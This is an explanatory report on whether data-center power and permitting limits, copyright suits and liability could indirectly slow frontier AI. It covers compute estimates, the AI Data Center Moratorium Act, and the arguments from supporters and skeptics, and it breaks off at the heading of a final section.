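# Slowing frontier AI indirectly through energy, permitting, copyright and liability

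## How frontier AI is built, and where power, permits, copyright and liability touch it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Examples include the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People who want such models to improve more slowly, usually because they fear what the models could do, have mostly argued for deliberate measures, such as a law or treaty that pauses development. Legal or physical constraints could also slow frontier AI indirectly, although their stated purpose is something else. Four of these constraints dominate the discussion. AI data centers need more electricity than many local grids can spare, and they need permits that counties and states can refuse. Developers train the models on books, articles and images whose owners can sue over the copying. People injured by an AI product can sue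 the company that made it.

Some people hope these pressures will slow frontier AI without a law requiring a pause, and others fear the same outcome. They disagree about whether these indirect routes are politically easier than a deliberate slowdown, and whether they would delay powerful AI or only make it more expensive to build.

When Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, it warned investors about all four pressures in its prospectus. Raimonde's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks* covers disputes over power, land and water, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* covers copyright claims over training, and Bryce's *Anthropic’s $1.5 Trillion IPO Is Coming. Where’s The Juice?* mentions the liability and insurance questions. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves against later shareholder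 suits, so the list is good evidence that these risks exist but not of how large they are.

### The inputs

Training and running a model both take enormous amounts of arithmetic, which is done on specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). People in the field use "compute" to mean both this work and the chips that do it. The research organization Epoch AI measures compute in equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the compute each company had access to at the end of 2025: about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These estimates have wide margins of error, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere between 1.0 and 2.5 million.

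OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, so a fight over a data center often involves the cloud company rather than the AI developer. Raimonde reports that in September 2026 Oracle invoked force majeure (a contract clause for events outside a party's control) over a New Mexico campus meant to supply OpenAI, after environmental groups and regulatory setbacks had complicated the campus's power supply. Anthropic told investors that it also relies on advanced chip factories in Taiwan, chiefly those of TSMC, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. No American county or utility commission has a say over those factories.

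According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, costs $32 billion for construction and equipment, covers an area larger than 450 soccer fields, takes a few thousand workers about two years to build, and uses as much electricity as Seattle. Power restricts where such a campus can go a good deal more than distance from users does. Distance hardly matters because a signal takes around 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes on the order of ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer.

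Electricity is cheap compared with the equipment it runs. Epoch AI's model of a typical US data center with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment puts the full annual cost at $8.5 billion. The model's assumptions about electricity price, cooling overhead and utilization imply a power bill of roughly $0.6 billion, or 7% of the total. Chip lifespan matters far more, since the yearly cost is about $13 billion if the chips last three years and $7 billion if they last seven. An older breakdown of the full cost of developing several models, in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), similarly attributed 2–6% to energy, 47–64% to hardware and 29–49% to research staff pay, including equity.

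Interconnection is the approval and construction work that lets a large user draw power from the grid. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) identifies it as the bottleneck that has pushed AI companies toward on-site power, which is generated beside the data center, usually from natural gas.

The remaining inputs are data and staff. Ostrovsky writes that the text used to train a modern language model amounts to a significant share of everything on the internet. Workers collect this text, remove duplicates and harmful material, and label part of it by hand.

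The leading developers have had little trouble finding the money for all of this. OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on research and development, against revenue of about $13 billion, according to Financial Times figures in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that computing alone would cost $50 billion in 2026, Quartz (2026) reported; the company spent roughly $30 million on it in 2017. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and equivalents at the end of June 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. The size of these sums matters wherever this report later asks whether a fee, a fine or a settlement can stop a developer.

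### The stages

Training builds a model, and inference runs it, but developers also spend heavily on computing before the main training run begins. Researchers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and build models that are never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares estimated training costs with total spending on research computing at three companies. The final runs behind released models accounted for 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The sample is small, two of the companies are well behind the frontier, and the figures measure dollars rather than calculations performed, but the gap is large enough that the finding still holds. Spending on experiments also explains why Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 likely took more compute in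 total than the earlier GPT-4.5, even though its final run used less.

The main run, or pre-training, comes next. Tens or hundreds of thousands of chips process the collected data for weeks or months, gradually adjusting the model's internal connections until it can predict and reproduce the patterns in the data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, identifies this stage as particularly sensitive to policies on computing and training data.

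Developers then refine the result, in part through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem or a piece of code, and the training program rewards good attempts so that similar ones become more likely. Each attempt requires running the model, which is why Denain and Wu call this training inference-heavy. Earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more data, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from such post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Between rounds of this work, developers measure what the model can do and look for dangerous abilities, then adjust it and measure again.

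Once the model is good enough, inference serves both paying customers and the developer's own staff, who use the model to write code, produce training data and run further experiments, sometimes before any public release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, with a larger share for research the year before. Management decides the split, and within technical limits the same chips can be used for either purpose.

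### Where each route acts

Limits on power and permits mainly affect future computing capacity. When a county rejects a data center or a utility cannot connect one, chips already running elsewhere keep running, and the loss comes at about the time the new site would have opened. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years. These limits can still have a large effect because capacity grows so quickly. OpenAI's data centers drew about 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 a year later, so roughly two-thirds of its capacity in December 2025 was new that year. Texas can also restrict existing capacity by curtailing or disconnecting large electricity users in a grid emergency. Anthropic's prospectus mentions this power and New York's pause on state permits for large new facilities, the Czech site SMARTmania reports in *Anthropic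 varuje před vlastním vstupem na burzu*.

The two constraints partly overlap. A developer that builds its own gas plant avoids the wait for a grid connection, but it still needs turbines, fuel, a pipeline and usually an air permit. Neither constraint is specific to one stage of development. A developer that is a gigawatt short can choose whether to cut back on experiments, a training run or service to paying customers.

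Copyright restricts the use of data, so it mainly affects data collection and pre-training. Infringement claims concern copying that has already happened, and lawsuits take years, so a court may well rule on a dataset after the developer has finished the model and begun work on its successor. In the United States, the outcome often depends on fair use, a defense that permits some copying without the owner's consent. A developer that loses could have to pay for past copying, or a court could restrict what it may train on or sell. These outcomes would affect the pace of research very differently.

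Liability applies last, after harm has occurred. A claimant has to connect an injury to the developer's conduct or product, and most people a model could injure encounter it only after deployment, so experiments and training runs produce few plaintiffs. The threat of damages can still affect earlier stages if a company that expects lawsuits tests for longer, holds back a feature or cannot buy insurance for a release.

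### Delay and cost

Capability delay is how much later a given level of AI ability arrives than it otherwise would. It is different from a cost increase, but reports of a project "hit" by opposition often don't make clear which occurred.

A permit condition can benefit residents without delaying AI capabilities. In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to open a 1-gigawatt campus in January 2028 and finish a new model there in December. Neighbors object, and the county approves the campus on condition that the developer pay double for electricity, with the surplus used to reduce household bills. By Epoch AI's cost figures, the campus's yearly cost rises from $8.5 billion to about $9.1 billion. Residents gain about $600 million a year, but the campus still opens in January and the model is still ready in December.

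Now suppose that the county asks for no money but withholds approval until October 2028, and that the developer has nowhere else to train. The price of electricity doesn't change, but the model arrives in September 2029, nine months late. If the developer can instead take chips away from its customers for those nine months, the delay shrinks, perhaps to nothing, and the customers wait instead. A delay in finishing the building is therefore only weak evidence that the model will be late. A higher electricity price delays the model only if it leads the developer to buy or use less computing.

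Release dates can mislead in the same way. If a company withholds a finished model from the public for six months over legal concerns, it has delayed a product. The model's capabilities already exist, and the company's researchers may be using them to build the next model.

### Five conditions

An indirect route can slow frontier AI only if it meets five conditions. If each had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the rest, the chance that all five held would be about 17%. They are unlikely to be independent, since a company rich enough to pay off its opponents can also afford to build elsewhere, so the conditions will tend to hold or fail together. The calculation only illustrates why a strong case for one condition does little to show that a route would work.

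1. It binds the leading developers. Most of the world's AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI, Epoch AI estimates, so a shortage could fall on everyone else while the leaders outbid them for what remains. A limit that catches one leader and spares its closest rival may change who reaches a given ability first, with little effect on when.

2. It reaches the computing that developers use for training or research. A constraint that leaves this work intact and slows only the service to customers delays the use of AI, and may reduce revenue, without postponing the next model. A copyright order meets the condition if it makes training runs impossible or less productive, and an injury judgment if it changes what a developer is willing to build.

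3. The developer cannot avoid it by substitution or relocation. Gas turbines can stand in for a grid connection, and licensed text for scraped text. Relocation means moving a blocked project to another county, state or country. Anthropic says that it is expanding its data centers abroad in order to depend less on the United States, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*. Escape need not be free or instant. Baron Fung, an analyst at Dell'Oro Group, expects developers to move demand when a site falls through, at some cost in time and money, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* relates, and any months lost in the move count as delay if nothing else fills the gap.

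4. It survives payment. Many opponents want something that money can supply, such as lower bills, royalties or compensation, and a developer that supplies it may get its permit, its data or its settlement. Anthropic has already promised to cover the increases in consumers' electricity prices that its own data centers cause. Other opponents want the project gone at any price.

5. It survives override. A state can displace a county's rule and Congress a state's, which lawyers call preemption; an appeals court can reverse a judgment, and a legislature can rewrite the statute behind it. Developers ask for some of this help openly. Anthropic supports federal permitting reform and faster grid interconnection, which would make it quicker and cheaper to bring new power online.

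## The case for slowing AI through permits, courts and utility rules

People who favor these routes turn to zoning boards, utility regulators and courts because those bodies have to hear an ordinary person's complaint, while Congress can ignore it. Few of them think a zoning board is the right body to govern AI, and the most ambitious proposal would have Congress itself stop construction nationwide.

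### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

In February 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont welcomed Denver's plan for a data center moratorium, a temporary stop to new projects. He shared local officials' concerns about land, water and electricity, but said in *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders) that these were "not the only reasons" to support one. He expected AI to eliminate tens of millions of jobs, and he cited experts who fear that it could escape human control. A month later he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed a national moratorium. According to their announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the bill is meant to "slow down the development of AI to give democracy a chance to catch up". Like a county ban, it would work by restricting construction, but it is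 unusual among the indirect routes because its sponsors openly want to slow AI.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, opens with findings that consist mostly of quotations from AI executives, billionaires and scientists. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each support slowing down if others do the same. The findings also quote the March 2023 open letter whose signatories asked AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and a later call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The sponsors are also concerned about lost jobs, the subject of six of the ten warnings at the start. The findings do not mention household bills or water,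 which are common concerns of local opponents.

The bill would prohibit building or upgrading AI data centers, including work already under way. A site of any size counts if it serves to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. A site that exceeds 20 megawatts, one-fiftieth of a 1-gigawatt campus, also counts, whatever it runs, if it has either server racks that can receive at least 20 kilowatts each or cooling systems that bring liquid to the hardware. Connected sites under common control count as one, so a developer could not stay under the 20-megawatt threshold by dividing a campus into small buildings.

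Data centers already in operation could keep running. But the definition includes equipment such as server racks, so the ban on upgrades might prevent an owner from replacing old chips with newer ones. The text is unclear on this point, which matters because a developer that can refit its existing buildings can keep adding compute without constructing new ones.

The moratorium has no end date. To lift it, Congress would have to pass one or more laws under which the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to ensure they are safe and effective and do not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity". The laws would also have to prevent job displacement and share the companies' wealth with the public. Data centers built afterwards could not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change, harm the environment or receive a subsidy. They would have to create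 union jobs, and affected communities could reject them. One of the laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of these conditions, so the list is best read as an opening demand.

The sponsors also anticipate relocation abroad, so they would require the Commerce Department to ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers, or for training and running models at scale, to any country without comparable laws. No state or county could impose such a ban. Even so, foreign data centers that already have their equipment could keep running, and China could still make its own chips.

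At the end of August 2026 the Senate bill was in committee with Sanders as its only sponsor (LegiScan, *US SB4214*, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez had introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors. By November it had 20, all Democrats, according to Heffernan's *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, a hostile commentary for investors. Democrats won both chambers that month, and on November 17 a group of current and incoming House members pressed for the bill again (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). President Trump, who wants more data centers, can veto it. A national moratorium therefore faces much the same obstacles as an openly declared pause, so the claim that indirect routes are politically easier has to rest on states, counties, regulators and courts. Sanders is pursuing direct limits as well as the moratorium, and in September he introduced a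 separate bill to ban superintelligence.

### Why start with data centers

Astra Taylor, a writer and organizer, and Saul Levin made the case for local fights in the *Guardian*, and Taylor restated it in Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*. They were answering Holly Buck, a professor of environment and sustainability at the University at Buffalo, who had called a moratorium a strategic blunder that would push environmental harm onto places with weaker rules. Buck would regulate AI as a public utility. Taylor likes the idea of democratic governance, but replies that "you need to have leverage to have any kind of democratic control". She argues that most citizens have to disrupt something because, unlike technology companies, they can't fund election campaigns or reach the president directly. Data centers give them "local chokepoints" where they can meet and refuse.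 She hopes the pressure will lead Democrats to propose regulation, a jobs guarantee and a requirement that AI run on green energy. She also disagrees with Buck about the goal, because she doubts that people want AI teaching their children or acting as their boss.

This argument can hold even if no model is delayed. As evidence that the strategy works, Taylor says the movement has drawn in people of all parties and changed the political conversation, but neither amounts to a concession from an AI company.

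David Karpf, a scholar of digital politics, makes an argument that depends on the industry slowing down. *The data center bankshot* responds to the columnist David Wallace-Wells, who had called data centers a distraction from the power of technology oligarchs. Karpf concedes that energy use would not be among his ten biggest worries about AI, and he calls local siting fights an "imperfect vessel" for the wider backlash. He defends them as a bankshot, a shot that reaches its target by bouncing off something else. In his account, local opposition slows the stream of product demonstrations and benchmark results that convinces investors a radically different world is about to arrive. Investors then lose faith, as they did with the metaverse, and what Karpf regards as a financial bubble bursts. That leaves the executives with less political power and the public with more room to write the rules.

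OpenAI spent more than twice its revenue in 2025, so at least one leading developer depends on investors' patience. The other steps in the argument are less certain. Opposition has to slow progress in the models themselves, since a company that keeps releasing better ones can easily convince investors of its promise. A shortage of data centers might also prolong the boom, because it would reduce the risk of overbuilding and let companies that already have capacity charge more for it.

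Karpf chooses local government mainly by elimination. He expects the White House not to listen, members of Congress to fear the industry's election spending, and the president or the courts to block any good law that passes. He thinks state and local representatives might listen. He compares zoning with copyright, which has become a general tool against online abuse. A person who finds a pornographic deepfake of herself on a platform will often get it removed sooner by alleging infringement than by reporting harassment. Karpf thinks it is a bad sign that copyright is the only tool that works, but he would still use it. The same reasoning applies to suits over training data or injuries, because a judge has to deal with a valid claim whether or not Congress has a policy on AI.

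Utility rules could also slow AI. *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025) quotes Julie Bolthouse, a land-use director at the Piedmont Environmental Council in Virginia, who says "there are different ways to pause". Data centers in her area have contracted for 47 gigawatts from the utility Dominion Energy, on a grid whose peak use is 23 gigawatts. Bolthouse wants approvals of new load to stop until someone works out how to serve it. She can make that case on engineering grounds alone, to people who have no opinion about AI.

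Some people whose main fear is human extinction propose joining the opposition to data centers. They reason that electing sympathetic candidates to Congress is slow and that a new member in the minority can pass very little, whereas data centers already anger many voters. Allying with those voters seems more promising to them than praising data centers while trying to win the same voters' support for technical regulation. They need not think a moratorium is good policy to take this view. One proposal is to add a clause to a county's data center ban that also forbids AI companies to release untested models there. The county may well lack the authority, but a legal fight would make people ask what an untested model is. A state ballot measure could carry a similar clause, and would put the question to every voter even if it failed.

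Others who share the fear are unconvinced. A local ban helps residents who want clean air and quiet, but it does little to protect humanity if the computing moves elsewhere. It could do harm if the new location is beyond the reach of laws that might have constrained the developer.

### Why a national moratorium

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, worries about relocation for a more practical reason. Its *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a collective action problem. A data center that connects to the grid in one town can raise bills for every customer in the utility's region, including people with no vote in that town. Developers who meet resistance also move to neighboring districts with weaker protections. After one project met opposition in Memphis, the developer moved it across the state line, where it affected the same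 air and water.

AI Now therefore wants a national stop for a fixed period, during which states, local governments and utility commissions could write their own rules. It also wants any federal regulation in the law to leave stricter state and local rules in force. The Sanders bill has no fixed period and no such clause, but it asks for federal approval of AI products, which AI Now's proposal does not. AI Now's argument about shared grids does not depend on AI being dangerous.

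The AI Now Institute sees options besides a national law. Brennan and Finn (2025) consulted dozens of community groups to compile measures for local and state officials in *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit*, and the institute's *Local Interventions* ranks the local ones roughly by strength, with outright bans and moratoria first. These proposals reflect a doubt about the boom itself. In *The Problem of Data Centers*, the institute argues that companies are building for projected demand that has little relation to any need they have demonstrated. If that is right, the public would lose little from a stop, but the case for one is much weaker if the demand is real.

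### Delay, leverage and coalition

Supporters often conflate three claims: that blocking projects delays AI, that it gives the public leverage for later regulation, and that it builds a coalition. Any one of them could be true while the other two are false.

Delay is the most demanding, because a leading developer has to lose computing that its research needs and be unable to replace it. A national halt to construction comes much closer to this than one county's refusal. If all construction had stopped during 2025, OpenAI would have had to outbid other users for existing capacity or do without the new capacity that made up roughly two-thirds of its year-end total. The effect would start small and grow for as long as the halt lasted. A six-month moratorium in one county, such as the one Prince George's County, Maryland, adopted in 2025, gives no comparable reason to expect a model to be delayed.

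Leverage can work even if no model is delayed. It requires companies that want to build badly enough to make concessions, opponents who can hold out until they get them, and someone on the other side with the power to grant the request. A county can exchange a permit for quieter fans or a payment, but it cannot set up federal review of AI models. Winning that review requires local refusals to add up to pressure on Congress. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) says a moratorium "isn't the end goal" but a means to democratic control.

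Using a moratorium as leverage works only if opponents of data centers agree to let building resume in return for concessions, which conflicts with the goal of delay. People who want AI slowed and people who want a bargain can support the same moratorium, then disagree about whether to accept the first serious offer. With the Sanders bill, for example, Congress could satisfy the conditions on utility bills, subsidies and union jobs, drop the one on approving AI products, and end the moratorium without any new check on AI models.

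The coalition will last only if residents who came to a hearing about noise or bills still care about AI once their local project is built or cancelled. Some evidence from Seattle is encouraging. Waging Nonviolence (2026) reports that a surge of community interest led local groups to hold a series of panel discussions about data centers and the AI industry before anyone had publicly announced a large project in the city, so a nuisance next door cannot explain the interest. The movement also crosses party lines. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, called for a moratorium on data centers after his party's losses in November, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). At an earlier hearing, he pressed experts on who is liable "when AI goes rogue".

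Most of what opponents say, though, is about the data centers themselves. ZNetwork's *the data center fight is going global* notes that opponents polled by Gallup most often named environmental harm and the lack of community consent as their reasons. In The New Republic's *Data Centers Are the Enemy We’ve All Been Waiting For*, Alli Finn of AI Now describes people who join the opposition because a proposal has appeared with little notice, and who then face traffic, diesel fumes and higher bills. The advocacy group Food & Water Watch campaigns for the Sanders bill, yet the letter it drafted for supporters, *Congress: No New Data Centers!*, cites water, electricity and the climate and doesn't mention loss of control over AI. In Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, one of the group's partner organizations asks for a ban on superintelligence as well.

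Supporters of a moratorium want different things. Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez, Karpf and the people who fear extinction want AI itself to slow down. Taylor wants public control, and less AI in some parts of life. AI Now wants construction to stop until public protections are in place. Many residents want only time, information and fair terms. In The Dalles, Oregon, Ruddock writes, journalists had to fight the city for records of how much water Google's data centers used. Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia supports a statewide moratorium, but would lift it for projects that do not raise water or power bills, do not pollute, and involve no secrecy agreements or sweetheart deals. A developer could meet all these conditions and still train a frontier model on the site.

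The group that wants fair terms is probably the larger one in Congress. House Democrats overwhelmingly supported a 2026 bill about who pays for data centers' power, according to Common Dreams, which dismissed its provisions as nonbinding suggestions. Only 20 had cosponsored the moratorium by November. Cosponsoring takes more commitment than a vote, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but the economist Matt Hasan made the same distinction when he told Newsweek that a coalition demanding accountability and one ready to halt construction nationally "are not the same". In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders applaud the local debates but worry that attention to data centers obscures the concentration of power in the companies that use them.

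## The case that these routes raise costs and move projects without slowing the frontier

Some critics of data center moratoria share the fear of AI that motivates the Sanders bill but doubt that stopping construction would delay the most capable models. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge calls the bill an "attempted double-bank shot", in which Congress would regulate buildings to limit compute and thereby hold back capabilities. She accepts that this might slow growth at the margins. Skeptics think the leading developers could make up for most of the lost compute by outbidding other users, building elsewhere, taking chips away from customers and using their existing chips more efficiently.

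A developer can combine these responses, so no single one has to cover the whole loss. Suppose a developer plans to have 4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of next year, half for research and half for customers, and local refusals block 1 gigawatt. The developer rents 0.3 gigawatts that other companies would have used, finds another site for 0.4 in time, and covers the remaining 0.3 by giving customers 1.7 gigawatts instead of 2. It pays more, but its researchers still have their 2 gigawatts and the next model arrives on schedule.

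### Outbidding other users

*NIMBYism as an AI governance tool?* (freedomandutility, 2024) asks whether NIMBYism ("not in my backyard"), or local opposition to building, could help govern AI. One commenter, GoodHorse413, thought the idea "rather silly" because AI companies would just pay more, and compared data centers with housing: "NIMBYism can't price rich people out of homes, only poor people." If zoning keeps homes scarce, rents rise and the poorest tenants leave first.

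By Epoch AI's figures, tripling the price of electricity would raise the yearly cost of a 1-gigawatt AI data center by only about 14%. The same increase would raise costs by 80% for a factory that spends 40% of its budget on electricity, so the factory would probably give up its power first.

A rich developer can also rent computing capacity that already exists. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, a rival developer, up to $120.5 billion for capacity in a deal that runs into 2029, Hindustan Times reports. The payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity. Anthropic has also promised Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more.

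The same reasoning applies to data. If copyright rulings had forced developers to buy licenses, a $1 billion bill would have added about 3% to OpenAI's spending in 2025, while a start-up might have been unable to pay it. Critics on the left and right therefore expect scarcity to help the largest companies. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) warns that a moratorium would probably worsen the concentration of wealth that its supporters want to stop. The libertarian Cato Institute worries that without enough data centers it will become harder to "start the next great company in a garage". Jeffrey Depp, in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026), argues that a freeze protects existing data centers from competition and favors companies that can afford to wait, lobby, litigate or move.

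Outbidding has a limit because it only redistributes existing compute. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in 2025. If construction stopped everywhere, a developer that used 10% of the available compute and kept tripling would need 30% after one year and 90% after two. Several developers growing at that rate would exhaust the supply sooner. The outbidding argument would be wrong if a leading developer cut its research compute even though it was willing to pay more than anyone else. Higher prices and complaints from start-ups would not count against the argument, since skeptics predict both.

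### Building elsewhere

David Willis and Jeff McNeely, Republican state representatives in North Carolina, oppose the local moratoria spreading through their state. They wrote in an opinion piece quoted by Carolina Journal that if North Carolina does not build a data center, "it gets built somewhere else", perhaps in Virginia or overseas. Depp explains that people still want the computing after a government prohibits building data centers.

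Purser contrasts nuclear weapons programs, which depend on rare materials that governments can control, with data centers, which require only land, electricity, cooling, fiber and chips. Of these, the most advanced chips are the easiest to restrict. She notes that after Singapore paused new data centers in 2019, computing capacity kept growing in the countries around it.

*Resolved*, a guide for competitive debaters, summarizes an argument by Stefan Bauschard that a refused project moves to the next county, then the next state, then the Gulf or Asia, and perhaps into orbit within a decade. The guide adds that even if Washington forbade American companies to build abroad, foreign companies could build the data centers and lease them to American ones. In Sunnucks's *Data center diaspora*, Stanislav Kazanov of the consulting firm Innowise expects developers to try friendlier states, federal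 land and campuses with their own power before they leave the country. He also thinks data centers for training are more likely to go abroad than those that serve American users. If he is right, supporters of these routes would have the least control over training, which they most want to slow.

Moving a project takes time, though, and some of the skeptics' own remarks suggest that it could take a lot. Depp writes that a developer has to coordinate land, fiber, grid rights, equipment orders and construction schedules, and that a delay to one of them can make the whole arrangement fail. Jon Sanders of the John Locke Foundation told Carolina Journal that local moratoria will probably have little practical effect because so few places have the power, transmission, water and land that a data center needs. A ban in an unsuitable county therefore stops nothing, but the same scarcity leaves a developer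 turned away from a suitable site with few alternatives. Going abroad has its own risks, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling*, points to the geopolitical trouble that data centers now face in the Gulf.

One could test the relocation argument by comparing a developer's total computing capacity on the date the refused site would have opened with the capacity it had planned to have by then. If the total is below the plan and stays there, the argument is wrong. If a replacement opens a year late, the argument is partly wrong, because the project moved but the developer went without the site's capacity for a year. A count of cancelled projects can't test the argument because it leaves out the replacements.

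### Taking chips from customers

The LessWrong post *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* predicts that companies would respond to a construction freeze by putting their money into better research on the computing they already had, or into power infrastructure for when construction resumed. Its author guesses that even a year-long freeze might delay frontier capabilities by only months.

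A developer can also move chips from customers to researchers, but only as many as its customers were using. With an even split between research and inference, like OpenAI's in 2025, a developer could lose half of its planned capacity and still do all its planned research if it cut off every customer.

At OpenAI's rate of growth, a complete freeze on new computing capacity would use up this reserve within a year. If OpenAI had split its 1.9 gigawatts evenly between research and customers at the end of 2025, research would have had about 0.95 gigawatts. If it had still had only the previous year's 0.6 gigawatts and could not rent more, even dropping every customer would have left research with over a third less than that. OpenAI would surely have kept many of its customers, since they provide revenue and help persuade investors to keep funding it. Reallocation is therefore a much better response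 to a modest shortage than to a long national halt.

During a shortage, skeptics expect customers to face higher prices, tighter usage limits or slower service while research continues as planned. If a developer instead cut back on experiments or training runs to protect its customers, the reallocation argument would fail.

### Getting more from each chip

Scarcity gives people a reason to economize. Depp writes that a higher electricity price or a longer wait for a connection may lead a developer to use less power, shift work to off-peak hours or change its technology. He thinks a ban works less well than a price, because developers can't learn from it which projects are worth their cost. Purser sees a similar effect in trade policy, where long-lasting American export controls can push countries such as China to make more efficient chips and develop their own suppliers. *Resolved* includes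 the argument that a moratorium could be good for AI development, because it might push researchers toward models that need less computing than today's.

Some improvements do not require a new model. If a model solves a task half the time, giving it two independent attempts and a reliable way to recognize a correct answer raises its success rate to 75%. Programmers need few chips to write the checking software, although each extra attempt uses some computing power.

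Developers already spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing, so they have strong reasons to economize even without a shortage. A shortage would cancel out its own effect only if it led to savings that developers would not have found anyway. A developer with 30% less computing than it planned would have to get 43% more from each unit than it otherwise would have to make up the difference, and the experiments that lead to such savings also need chips. Efficiency gains during a shortage therefore don't prove that efficiency made up for the lost computing. If developers short of computing reached a given ability later than similar developers with plenty, the gains were not enough.

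### The race with China

Other critics oppose a moratorium because they expect it to slow American AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason in *AI Relies on Data Centers* that the Sanders bill might as well be called the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act". Lacalle, in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift* (2026), argues that how fast a country adds compute matters more than how much it already has. He says a shortage of advanced chips holds China back, while electric power and politics hold back the United States, so every year of American delay gives Chinese chipmakers time to catch up.

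This objection is in tension with the other four arguments. If developers can outbid, relocate, reallocate and economize their way around a moratorium, they will spend more but keep their lead. They would lose it only if those responses were not enough. Critics often make both claims. Donald Kimball, in *A data center moratorium would be a gift to China*, writes in a single sentence that a moratorium would fail to slow AI and would put the United States at a disadvantage to China. He later says that construction would continue in the United States at a "slower, more expensive rate". The Washington Examiner's editorial *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* concludes that a moratorium would ensure that "someone else wins", which is hard to reconcile with its headline.

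As long as American developers are ahead, slowing them slows the frontier. The Washington Examiner's *America’s AI doomers are doing Beijing’s work* therefore can't reconcile the claims by saying that a moratorium would slow American AI but not AI in general. Suppose American developers would reach some ability in January 2028 and Chinese developers a year later. A moratorium that set the Americans back five months would delay the frontier by five months and leave them seven months ahead. If it set them back eighteen months, China would get there first, but not until January 2029, so the frontier would still arrive a year late. Unless Chinese developers speed up, a moratorium that erased the American lead would delay the frontier by at least the length of that lead. If Lacalle is right that chips are what limit China, electricity that American data centers don't use would do little to speed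 it up.

The claims are easier to reconcile if the race is about something other than capability. Kimball cares mostly about adoption and wants developers around the world to build on American platforms. Higher costs could drive them away even if the best models were still American. Purser worries that the United States would lose leverage over data centers that moved abroad. Critics can also apply the two claims to different policies. The Washington Times (2026) would let local governments pause construction because companies could then build elsewhere in the country, but opposes a federal ban because it would probably push investment overseas.

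### What money cannot buy yet

Supporters can answer that even the richest buyer cannot get gas turbines or grid connections before they are built. Oracle, a large company with every reason to deliver, still invoked force majeure over the New Mexico campus meant for OpenAI. The Washington Times, which opposes a federal moratorium, says that electricity projects typically take about four and a half years to connect to the grid. Depp complains that moratoria "manufacture no transformers", but the shortage he describes also helps the supporters' case, because it limits how much computing anyone can add for now.

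While the supply of turbines is fixed, a higher bid changes only who gets the next one. A leading developer that pays for priority still gets its turbine on time, and a weaker buyer waits, as the outbidding argument predicts. The supporters' reply therefore holds only when the leading developers together want more turbines than manufacturers can deliver, or when money does not buy priority, for example because a utility connects customers in the order they applied or a state has stopped issuing permits.

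High prices also increase supply over time. GE Vernova is investing nearly $166 million in western Pennsylvania factories that make high-voltage and gas-turbine equipment, according to Depp, who sees data center demand as a reason for such investment. But the added supply can come too late for a developer, for example if it needs power in 2028 and the extra turbines arrive in 2029.

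## The case that using unrelated grievances damages AI governance

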